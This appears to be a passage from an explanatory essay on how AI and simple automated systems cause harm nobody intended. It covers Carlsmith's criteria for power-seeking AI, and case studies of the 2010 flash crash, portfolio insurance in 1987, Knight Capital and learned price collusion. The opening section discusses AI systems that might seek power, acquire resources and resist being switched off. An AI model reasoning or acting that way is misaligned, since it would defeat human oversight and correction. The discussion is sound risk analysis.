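For some researchers the important distinction is between damage that sits still and damage that fights back. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that when a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage "remains passive". Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to avoid being cleaned up. A sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong objectives might be trying to do exactly that. Carlsmith reserves this worry for systems that meet three criteria:

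- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

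Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans and understands its situation may conclude that it will achieve more with more money or computers, and nothing if people switch it off. It could act on those conclusions without malice. A system that does not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it will not try to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how such a system could threaten humanity's whole future before people noticed and corrected the problem.

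Existing narrow systems fail different criteria. A thermostat does not plan. Carlsmith says that AlphaGo plans but models only the Go board. Some self-driving cars plan routes and predict what other drivers will do, but Carlsmith doubts that their models are broad enough to predict what would happen if the cars resisted being switched off. Knight's router met none of the criteria. It took 45 minutes to stop because the staff were confused, not because the software resisted.

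Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains why even useful machines may never start working against people. She describes a spectrum of goal-directedness that runs from a thermostat towards a system that would keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. In between, she imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". The rules reliably produce a tidy house, but we shouldn't expect the robot to find strange new ways to tidy. Grace calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents" and thinks businesses may often prefer them, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules.

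This argument identifies a real difference, but it concerns existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He also expects a wide variety of systems that lack planning or strategic awareness, some of which may have large impacts on the world. A financial crisis or a regional war would have a large effect on society but fall far short of existential catastrophe.

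Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly define catastrophe as globally devastating harm or a threat to human existence, autonomy or potential. They call the deaths of pedestrians hit by self-driving cars tragic but not catastrophic, and say that a system would probably need much more power to do catastrophic damage. But they note that people might hand over that power, for example if armed forces gave AI systems control of drones. A system given enough power would not need to seek more to cause a catastrophe, so it would not be reassuring that its harm is limited by the power it already has.

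Passive damage can also be hard to stop. In a footnote, Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, because they copy themselves, though they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. The internet worms were narrow programs with no goal in the strong sense, and cleaning one computer did not stop them if another could reinfect it. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without planning to, because the ones that happen to survive multiply. A profitable trading strategy may spread between firms for a similar reason, and if a regulator tries to ban it, the firms' lawyers will fight the ban even though the software can't.

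A system can do harm without resisting shutdown if the harm happens before anyone can intervene. After firing, the crew of the Vincennes could have shut down their ship's weapons at any time, but that would not have saved the airliner.

Some people make the stronger claim that any machine able to devastate the world would already count as goal-directed. To do so much damage while people tried to prevent it, the machine would have to succeed in many domains and circumstances. On this view, having a goal means reliably bringing about an outcome in many circumstances. Ngo once argued similarly that a police program could not go on boosting its measured success for long if surveys kept revealing its failures. To suppress the surveys and overcome people's objections, it would need reasoning about as general as a human's. He no longer fully endorses the passage, because he had mistakenly taken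 someone else's scenario to be about narrow systems, but the argument can be made without that scenario.

The argument works well for slow harms that people notice and oppose. It fails when there is no time for opposition, or when competence in one domain is enough to cause the harm. If a country wired its nuclear missiles to launch whenever a sensor registered a large explosion, the launcher would need only the logic of a thermostat, and a false reading could kill millions. Defenders of the claim can reply that nuclear weapons would have caused this disaster, with the automation playing a minor part. That classification may be fair, but the sensor would still have started the war. And if "goal" means broad competence, the claim is true by definition, so no accident could count against it.

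Groups of systems are a harder case. Carlsmith deliberately leaves open the possibility that many interacting systems could together form a system that plans, even if none of them plans on its own. Nobody has shown that a market full of trading programs plans in this way, and the unplanned effects discussed so far can occur without such planning.

### People as the cause

People can use an AI system that has no goals of its own to cause harm. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert could develop a new bioweapon with a model that was powerful only in biology. The article accepts that losing control of AI would require general intelligence, but argues that many other serious risks would not.

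Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, shows how people and software can divide the work. People spent years choosing the target and gathering intelligence, and the software then did the damage without understanding why. A group of planners with a powerful narrow tool could together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, even though the tool has only the first. Such a group still differs in practice from an AI system that plans for itself, because police can arrest its members, governments can threaten them, and each person can direct only so many machines at once.

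Deliberate attacks are important but mostly fall outside this question, because somebody foresaw the harm and wanted it. They become relevant when their effects go beyond the plan, as when the Stuxnet worm spread to computers far outside Iran.

Negligence is a better explanation of accidents such as Knight's loss and Uber's crash, and even Perrow blamed managers for most of the best-known disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about slower harms such as inequality and mass surveillance. They expect these to come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, with AI as an amplifier. Blaming negligence is also more practical than blaming "the algorithm", which would have given other brokers an excuse, because the SEC could fine Knight $12 million and so give them a reason to check their systems.

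Knight's negligence explains why something went wrong, but the loss reached $460 million because of the router's speed and market access. A clerk who misread the same 212 orders might have bought too many shares, but a colleague would probably have noticed within hours, and no clerk could have made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Either a careful firm or a slower machine could have prevented the loss, so both the negligence and the router were causes.

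Calling every such accident negligent is also a problem, because negligence means failing to guard against something a reasonable person would have foreseen. If every large accident were due to negligence, none would be unpredictable in any strong sense. But if nobody could reasonably have foreseen an effect, nobody was negligent in failing to prevent it, and it must have another explanation. The trading firms that paused in 2010 are a plausible example, since each had a good reason to pause.

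Structural risks are hard to blame on negligence too. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence. If one country gets much better at tracking another's missile submarines, the second country may put its missiles on higher alert. That makes a mistaken launch more likely, even though no machine has malfunctioned and nobody has been careless or malicious. People are still the cause in one sense, since they made all of these choices. But telling them to be more careful would not help much, because each government would think it already was.

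### Where the views part

All of these views can accommodate Knight's loss, so accidents of that kind will not settle the dispute. It depends on five questions.

One test of the negligence account is whether large effects arise when nobody has been careless or malicious. Crashes that investigators can trace to one firm's mistake support the account, while crashes that happen only when many sensible decisions combine count against it. Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without being told to would be especially hard to explain as negligence.

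A second question is whether the damage stays contained. A market crash in which prices recover by the afternoon supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, unless lenders or pension funds lost money in the meantime or the rules written after that crash fail in the next one.

People also disagree about whether more capable systems would help. Carlsmith's argument implies that capability becomes most dangerous when it comes with planning and strategic awareness. Without those abilities, greater capability could make a system safer, as it might have done for Knight's router, but it could also lead people to give the system more authority.

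Weapons may differ from markets, where an exchange can halt trading and cancel some trades afterwards. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and a country under attack has good reason to ignore a request to pause.

Ngo's confidence depends on people being able to foresee the kind of failure, if not its date. "Fairly predictable" may be right if simulations can reveal dangerous combinations of programs before firms or armies use them. But if simulations mostly reproduce past crashes, safeguards will protect only against kinds of failure that have already happened.

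## How simple trading programs produced crashes nobody designed

Exchanges record every trade, so market crashes are unusually well-documented cases of simple programs doing damage that nobody planned. Economists have studied the flash crash of 6 May 2010 in detail but still disagree about its cause. The official account is a joint staff report by the American futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, released on 30 September 2010.

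### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash started in a futures contract called the E-mini, which tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system, and each was then worth about $55,000. Investors use them to bet on the whole share market or to protect themselves against a fall in it. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt, and it was getting harder to buy or sell without moving the price.

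At 2:32 p.m. New York time, Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it already owned. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price and with no limit on how fast it could finish. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, an earlier sale of this size by the company had taken more than five hours, using a mix of staff and programs that took account of price and time.

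High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought some of the contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who profit when two nearly identical things have different prices. The arbitrageurs bought cheap E-minis in Chicago and sold the matching shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the selling from futures to shares almost instantly. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey began to respond seven or eight thousandths of a second after a price change in Chicago, about twice as long as light takes to cover that distance.

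From 2:41 the high-frequency traders sold what they had bought, and the E-mini and SPY each fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Too few other buyers appeared, so the high-frequency traders passed E-mini contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the market's volume, but ended up with only about 200 more. The E-mini fell a further 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

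This "hot potato" trading probably made Waddell & Reed's program sell faster. Kyle points out in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the program set its pace by volume, which had surged. A simplified calculation shows how such a feedback loop could keep growing. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times in the next minute, counting the first sale. Selling *S* contracts then adds *nS* to the volume, and the program sells another 0.09*nS* in response. If *n* is 2, the extra selling soon dies out. But if *n* is more than about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09), each round of selling is bigger than the last, even if no other investor places an order.

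By 2:45:28 offers to buy totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's safeguard does this when a chain of stop orders would move the price by more than six index points, which was then roughly half a per cent. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. People could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

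Many individual shares fell further than the E-mini, and some hit their lowest prices after it had started to recover. Firms' programs had stopped trading because they detected sharp price moves or mismatched data, and some market makers had withdrawn altogether. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

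Accenture shares traded at one cent without anyone having decided they were worth that. Market makers who had to quote a price at all times often posted placeholders when they did not want to trade, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at almost $100,000. They never expected anyone to accept these prices, but once the serious offers were gone, the exchanges' computers matched customers' orders with the placeholders.

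### The sell order

The joint report treats Waddell & Reed's sale as the trigger. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, provides the best evidence for this view. It uses records identifying the account on each side of every E-mini trade, and sorts more than 15,000 accounts by how they behaved. During the fall, investors building large selling positions that day sold about 34,000 more contracts than those building large buying positions bought. High-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed that much selling. Other short-term traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

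But the program sold only about 35,000 of its contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 afterwards, at a faster rate, while prices were rising. A large sale at that speed doesn't always cause a crash, so the lack of buyers before the pause must have mattered too.

The data company Nanex has also argued that the program never pushed the price down directly, because it only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Kirilenko and colleagues cite evidence against this from the economists Menkveld and Yueshen. Using Waddell & Reed's own trading data, the two found that half of the firm's orders were market orders, which sell at once to the highest bidder.

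The sale explains the timing of the crash and much of the shortage of buyers in Chicago, but not why Accenture's shares fell to a cent while those of most other large companies did not.

### High-frequency trading

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, who are often blamed for the crash, followed almost the same trading pattern during the fall as on the three previous days. The slower market makers' pattern did change. The researchers identified 16 high-frequency accounts from trading on those earlier days, so that an account would stay in the group even if it acted strangely on 6 May. To measure the pattern, they compared the change in the group's holdings each second with price changes in that second and the 20 seconds before it.

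This result shows only that the high-frequency traders followed their usual strategy, though it is sometimes taken to clear them of blame. On ordinary days that strategy included selling to the last buyers at a given price just before the price dropped. High-frequency traders made about 34 per cent of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55 per cent of the last 100 before a drop. This does little harm when new buyers soon arrive at the next price down. On 6 May few did. Shortly before the pause, as the price was falling sharply, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

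The test also had little data for detecting a change, because the fall lasted less than 14 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues could see only completed trades, so their data would not show whether a firm reacted to the fall by cancelling its offers to buy. That is a serious gap, because cancelling offers is one of the main ways that liquidity disappears.

High-frequency traders probably made the crash worse but did not start it. Their role matters to the wider question because their programs became dangerous without malfunctioning or even doing anything new.

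### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked alone in London, with manipulating the E-mini market. He had been misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders he intended to cancel, which is called spoofing. He had asked a software company to modify an ordinary trading program so that it would keep several large sell orders a few steps above the best price. The orders were close enough to that price for other traders to see but unlikely to be filled, and the program moved them whenever the market moved.

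According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), Sarao ran the program from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time on the day of the crash. By the end, it was showing 3,600 contracts for sale, worth up to about $200 million and nearly equal to all the offers to buy. The E-mini fell 3.6 per cent during that time. Sarao also placed 135 large orders by hand between 1:33 and 2:45, and cancelled 132 before anyone could trade with them.

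The joint report did not mention any of this. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, said the investigators had every order but did not look for spoofing, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015). The report's omission of Sarao is therefore not evidence that he was harmless.

The timing fits poorly with the case against Sarao, however. According to the complaint, prices usually rebounded when he switched the program off, but on 6 May he switched it off at 2:40 and the price collapsed a minute later. He also used the program on at least 442 days, only one of which had a crash like this.

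Aldrich and colleagues tried to measure how much orders like Sarao's could move the price. They compared the balance of buy and sell orders with the price change over the next five seconds, using data from 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011. They estimated that adding 2,400 contracts at the levels he typically used would lower the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent). The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause, about 37,000 times as much.

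They concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen his trading leading to one. But their estimate is based mostly on calm days, and 3,600 fake contracts may have mattered more when genuine buyers were scarce. They also concede that nobody can rule out that some programs were watching for imbalances among these more distant orders and prompted other traders to leave the market.

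In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted in a settlement of the civil case that he contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash, but not that he caused the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still said only that his trades "may have contributed". His orders may have helped scare away some buyers, but they are a poor explanation for the sudden fall after 2:41.

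### The structure of the market

Some people think it is a mistake to look for a culprit. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to nuclear plants because both have Perrow's combination of complexity and tight coupling. On this view, the market was so fragile that any one of many ordinary events could have set off the crash.

This is the best explanation of how a sale of futures in Chicago led to shares trading at one cent in New York. It covers the arbitrageurs' trades, the firms that paused when their data looked wrong, and the placeholder prices. But the market had the same structure on 5 May, when there was no crash, so structure alone can't explain why the crash happened when it did. The explanation is also hard to test, because nobody can rerun the day without the sale or without Sarao. Aldrich and colleagues note that researchers don't know what rules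 most of the programs were following.

The cause of the recovery is also disputed. The joint report suggests that the five-second pause gave buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause in the public record of SPY trades. From about the start of the crash, some trades appeared in the record later and later, which mixed old, higher prices with new ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have left because they couldn't trust the data and come back once they could. The pause had happened just before, so the two effects are hard to separate, and Aldrich and colleagues call their idea preliminary.

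Aldrich and colleagues also found that the pause did not restore normal trading right away. For roughly ten minutes after it, SPY orders on Nasdaq stopped responding to price changes in Chicago in the usual way. For about three of those minutes, SPY was noticeably more expensive than the E-mini, a gap that arbitrageurs should have been able to profit from easily. They suspect that many arbitrageurs had reached the limits on how much they could hold after buying E-minis as prices fell.

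The explanations are mostly compatible. A large sale while traders were nervous probably started the fall, high-frequency trading sped it up, and the links between markets spread it to shares unrelated to the original sale. Sarao probably contributed little.

The crash only partly supports blaming such accidents on negligence or malice. Sarao was trying to deceive other traders, and Waddell & Reed was arguably careless to use a program that ignored prices on a day when traders were so nervous. But tying sales to volume is usually sensible, because heavy trading normally means there are plenty of buyers. The rule failed because much of the volume on 6 May came from programs trading with each other.

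### Portfolio insurance in 1987

A simple trading rule called portfolio insurance contributed to the crash of Monday 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6 per cent in one day. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, two finance professors at Berkeley, had developed the strategy to protect pension funds and other large investors from losses. A fund using it sold shares, or stock index futures, as prices fell and bought them back as prices rose. Despite the name, no company promised to pay for the fund's losses.

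In one simple version, a fund has $100 million and wants never to have less than $80 million. It keeps three times the difference between those amounts in shares, which is $60 million, and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund has $94 million, of which $54 million is in shares. The difference is now $14 million, so the fund should have only $42 million in shares and has to sell $12 million. If its selling helps to push prices down by another 10 per cent, it has to sell another $8.4 million.

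Portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares as prices fall, works for a single fund that is too small to affect prices. By October 1987, funds with between $60 billion and $90 billion in shares were using it. The presidential task force on the crash, chaired by Nicholas Brady, reported in January 1988 that a typical version of the rule required a fund to sell at least 20 per cent of its shares after prices fell 10 per cent. Prices fell by about 10 per cent from Wednesday to Friday in the week before the crash. The funds should therefore have sold at least $12 billion in shares by Friday evening, but they had sold less than $4 billion.

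Other traders knew that the funds had a lot left to sell, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at a lower price. On Monday the portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion in futures, more than 40 per cent of the volume excluding market makers' trades. Arbitrageurs carried some of that selling into the share market, as they would in 2010.

Portfolio insurance probably made the American crash faster and deeper, but it was not the only cause and may not have been the main one. In 1988 the economist Richard Roll pointed out that share prices had fallen during the month of the crash in all 23 national markets he examined, and by more than 20 per cent in 19 of them. Few of those countries had much portfolio insurance, and markets with computer-directed trading did not fall further than the others. Some of the foreign falls may have been a reaction to New York, but several Asian and European markets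 were already falling on Monday before New York opened.

The case is also weaker evidence about autonomous machines than the flash crash is. Computers calculated how much to sell, but people usually placed the orders, and by Friday the funds were selling much less than the rule required. A mechanical rule can therefore contribute to a crash even when people carry it out, if enough of them follow it.

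### Knight Capital in 2012

A fault in Knight's own router caused its accident on 1 August 2012. The router bought and sold 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and unlike in a market crash, the loss would have been large whatever strategies other traders were using.

Knight's failure shows how hard it can be to fix a fast system while it is running. According to the SEC's settlement order, Knight's staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where a technician had installed it correctly. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so the fault spread from one server to all eight. Removing a new program when things go wrong is normally sensible, but here it made the problem worse because the staff had misunderstood the cause.

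Waddell & Reed's program and Knight's router each split a large order into small ones, and both did harm by sending orders without checking whether they still made sense. Knight's system had a fault that an engineer could have found by inspecting that system alone. But Waddell & Reed's program followed its instructions and completed the sale the company wanted, so an engineer who inspected only that program would have found nothing wrong with it.

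### In what sense nobody could have predicted them

The designers did not foresee any of the three events, so all three were unpredictable in the weakest sense. The events differ in whether they were unpredictable in the two stricter senses.

| Event | Could testing each part alone have revealed the danger? | Had people foreseen this kind of event, if not its date? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of October 1987 | No. Each fund's rule worked if few others used it | Yes. An economist had described the danger beforehand |
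| Flash crash of May 2010 | Probably not. Most of the programs appear to have worked as intended | Partly. The futures exchange had prepared for it, but the share market had not |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Yes. Retesting the old code could have exposed the fault | Yes. The SEC had already written a rule against it |

Before the 1987 crash, the economist Sanford Grossman explained why portfolio insurance could be dangerous. Investors can protect themselves from a fall by buying put options, which give them the right to sell at a fixed price. When many people want these options, their price rises, and other traders can see that a lot of investors are worried. Portfolio insurance copies the effect of an option without anyone having to buy one, so other traders don't see that sign and can't tell how much selling a fall will set off. Someone could have found this out by adding up all the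 funds' plans, but not by testing one fund's rule. The crash was therefore unpredictable in the strong sense only to people who looked at each fund separately.

The flash crash has the best claim to being unpredictable in that sense, because no single total would have been enough to predict it. Someone would have needed to know how Waddell & Reed's rule would respond to high-frequency trading, when other firms' programs would pause, and where the placeholder prices were. Competing firms kept this information secret. Even so, the Chicago exchange already had a safeguard against chains of stop orders, so its staff had foreseen at least part of what happened. Regulators added similar protection for individual shares only after the crash. In October 2014, prices of American government bonds rose and fell sharply within minutes, and Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part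 of a "new normal". If they are right, sudden crashes are now familiar events, though their timing is still unknown.

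## Whether programs can coordinate against the public without intending to

A crash is brief and obvious to everyone in the market, but pricing programs could do less noticeable harm by keeping prices high for years. Rival firms usually have to talk to each other to keep prices high, because each could win customers by undercutting the others, so competition law focuses on agreements. If programs can learn to keep prices high without an agreement, harmful coordination doesn't require intent.

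### How a pricing program learns

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989. The program keeps a table with one entry, called a Q-value, for every combination of a situation and an action. Each entry estimates how much profit the action will bring in that situation, including profit in later rounds. After each round the program updates the one entry it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

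Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *π* is the profit just earned and *s*′ is the next situation. The term max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest table entry for *s*′. The learning rate *α* sets how much the latest experience counts, and the discount factor *δ* sets how much future profit counts.

Suppose two sellers each choose between a high price and a low one. If both choose high, each earns 10, and if both choose low, each earns 6. If only one chooses low, that seller earns 12 and the other earns 3. In a single round, the low price earns more whatever the rival does, so competition should leave both sellers with 6.

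Suppose one seller's program has a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and both sellers charged the high price last round. For that situation, its table has 82 for the low price and 81 for the high price, so it charges the low price. The rival keeps its price high, and the program earns 12. The program has now just undercut its rival, and its best entry for this new situation is only 65, because the rival has usually cut its own price at this point. The program updates the 82 to 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × (12 + 0.9 × 65) = 80.85. That is less than 81, so the next time both prices are high, the program will keep its price high.

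Nothing in the formula refers to the rival's profit or to an agreement. The program also has to try some actions at random, since otherwise it would never correct an estimate that was too low. It usually does this often at first, then less over time.

### The experiment of 2020

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had such programs compete in a simulated market. In the main version, two programs each chose among 15 prices, ranging from below the competitive price to above the monopoly price. Each remembered only the last round's two prices, which gave 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 entries. A run normally ended once both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. The researchers did 1,000 runs for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimenting.

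They measured the result by the profit gain, which is the increase in profit above the competitive level divided by the increase a monopoly would achieve. It is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. In the two-seller example, an average profit of 9 would give (9 − 6) ÷ (10 − 6) = 0.75. The programs' average gain was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

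High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have learned badly. Economists usually reserve the word for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding those who keep to them and punishing those who don't. Calvano and colleagues therefore took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that cut first earned less than if it had left its price alone.

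The gain also shrank when punishment could not work. Programs with no memory priced almost competitively, and lowering the discount factor to 0.35 cut the gain to 0.16. The theory of collusion predicts this, because the threat of a price war does little to deter a seller who cares little about future profits.

Later researchers have questioned whether the programs were punishing anything. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) suggests that they may just drift back to their usual prices after a disturbance. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, looked for a punishment mechanism in five ways, and found none. Once two programs stop learning, they follow fixed rules for moving among 225 possible pairs of prices, so they must eventually fall into a repeating pattern whatever the rules are. A return to the old price is therefore weak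 evidence of a strategy. The economists Epivent and Lambin had also found that the programs react the same way whether a rival raises or lowers its price, even though a price increase gives them nothing to punish.

Calvano and colleagues have one piece of evidence against the drift explanation. After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next round before recovering, which is odd if they were merely drifting back to the earlier price. But the newer audits test the point more directly, and the drift explanation is probably right for this type of program. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes the high price as "a convention the pair keeps", which looks much less like a conspiracy, although customers pay the same either way.

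### From the simulation to real shops

The most obvious objection is that the programs learn far too slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds on average. German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). At that rate, 850,000 rounds would take about 97 years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. To test the second idea, they paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what each program had learned applied only to its old partner. The new pairs recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original 97 years, but that could still mean almost ten years. Faster learning methods are a better reply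 to the objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* finds that a more advanced family of algorithms learns collusive prices much faster in some runs. The objection therefore applies to basic Q-learning but not to learning software in general, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

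The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Random changes in demand lowered the gain only to between 0.70 and 0.80, but the gain fell below 0.60 when one seller kept entering and leaving the market. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting changes in a single firm's costs. Such changes would make it hard to tell whether a rival cut its price as an attack or because its supplies had become cheaper.

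Results also depend on how the programs learn. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared programs that learn only from the prices they charge with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that the programs that learned only from their own prices kept them close to the monopoly level, while the others priced competitively. Other researchers covered by the survey found no collusion when the programs experimented enough. Engineers could therefore design programs that avoid the problem, but a firm that earns more from programs that keep prices high has little reason to switch.

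### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence from a real market. German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time since 2013, and pricing software that learns became widely available to them in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred this from the prices.

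Clark and Ershov (2023) explain how the researchers identified petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. They looked at how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of those weeks fell within a four-week period, they counted the station as having adopted the software. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes were in the summer of 2017.

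Stations that buy new software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's head office may subsidise software for all its stations, a decision that shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. The researchers estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15 per cent.

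The increase appeared only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent. If better demand prediction were the explanation, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitors, since they can use software to predict demand too.

These numbers depend on how the researchers identify adopters. In the 2021 version of the study, which used three measures instead of four, Assad and colleagues counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9 per cent. The result for areas with two stations hardly changed, at 38 per cent. Prices there rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

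That version also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. The stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Both findings are consistent with the programs gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

But the same prices could have other explanations. Rival stations may have bought software from the same supplier, which could coordinate its customers' prices much as the organiser of an ordinary cartel would. Clark and Ershov say they could not observe who used which program, and they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved. Fast reactions can also raise prices without learning. If a station's owner knows that a rival will match any cut within minutes, the owner gains nothing by cutting, even if the rival's program follows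 a fixed rule written by a person. Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015. The economists Brown and MacKay showed in a model that competition between pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion.

The delay of a year counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because a matching rule should work from the first day, though people could have adjusted the software's settings over that year. *Learning to Charge More* notes that the study could not observe the learning inside the programs. The study is therefore good evidence that margins rise when all the local competitors automate, but weaker evidence that the programs taught themselves to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that another economist, Musolff, has found patterns on Amazon consistent with collusion without an agreement, so petrol may not be a special case.

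### Traders that learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, ask whether trading programs could do something similar. In their simulated market, a few traders know what an asset is worth. Others buy and sell at random, which the researchers call noise, and a third group responds to the price but ignores news. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the first two groups. If the informed traders all buy heavily when the asset is cheap, the price jumps and most of their profit disappears, so they would earn more by forming a cartel and buying less.

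When Q-learning programs replaced the informed traders, two mechanisms led them to trade cautiously and earn profits above the competitive level.

The first way works when there is little noise and many investors ignore news, because the price then shows whether someone has traded heavily. The programs trade cautiously while price moves are moderate. After a large move, they all trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profits, and then return to caution. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence", though each program only looks up recent prices and values in its table.

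They call the second way "artificial stupidity", and it appears when there is a lot of noise. Suppose a bold strategy gains 30 or loses 10 with equal probability, averaging 10, while a cautious strategy always earns 6. A program starts with estimates of 8 for the bold strategy and 6 for the cautious one. It has a learning rate of 0.2 and, for simplicity, ignores future profits. A single loss cuts the bold estimate to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−10) = 4.4. The program then switches to the cautious strategy, and the bold estimate stays too low unless the program happens to try the bold strategy again. A lucky first result would raise the estimate to 12.4, but the program would keep using the bold strategy and soon correct the error. Bad luck is therefore much more likely than good luck to leave a lasting mistake.

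A trader who made this mistake alone would lose by it, but when all of them make it, their caution keeps the price from moving much and they all earn more than they would by competing. Their behaviour is correlated, but it isn't herding, because none of these programs copies another. Some researchers have looked for herding in traders built on large language models.

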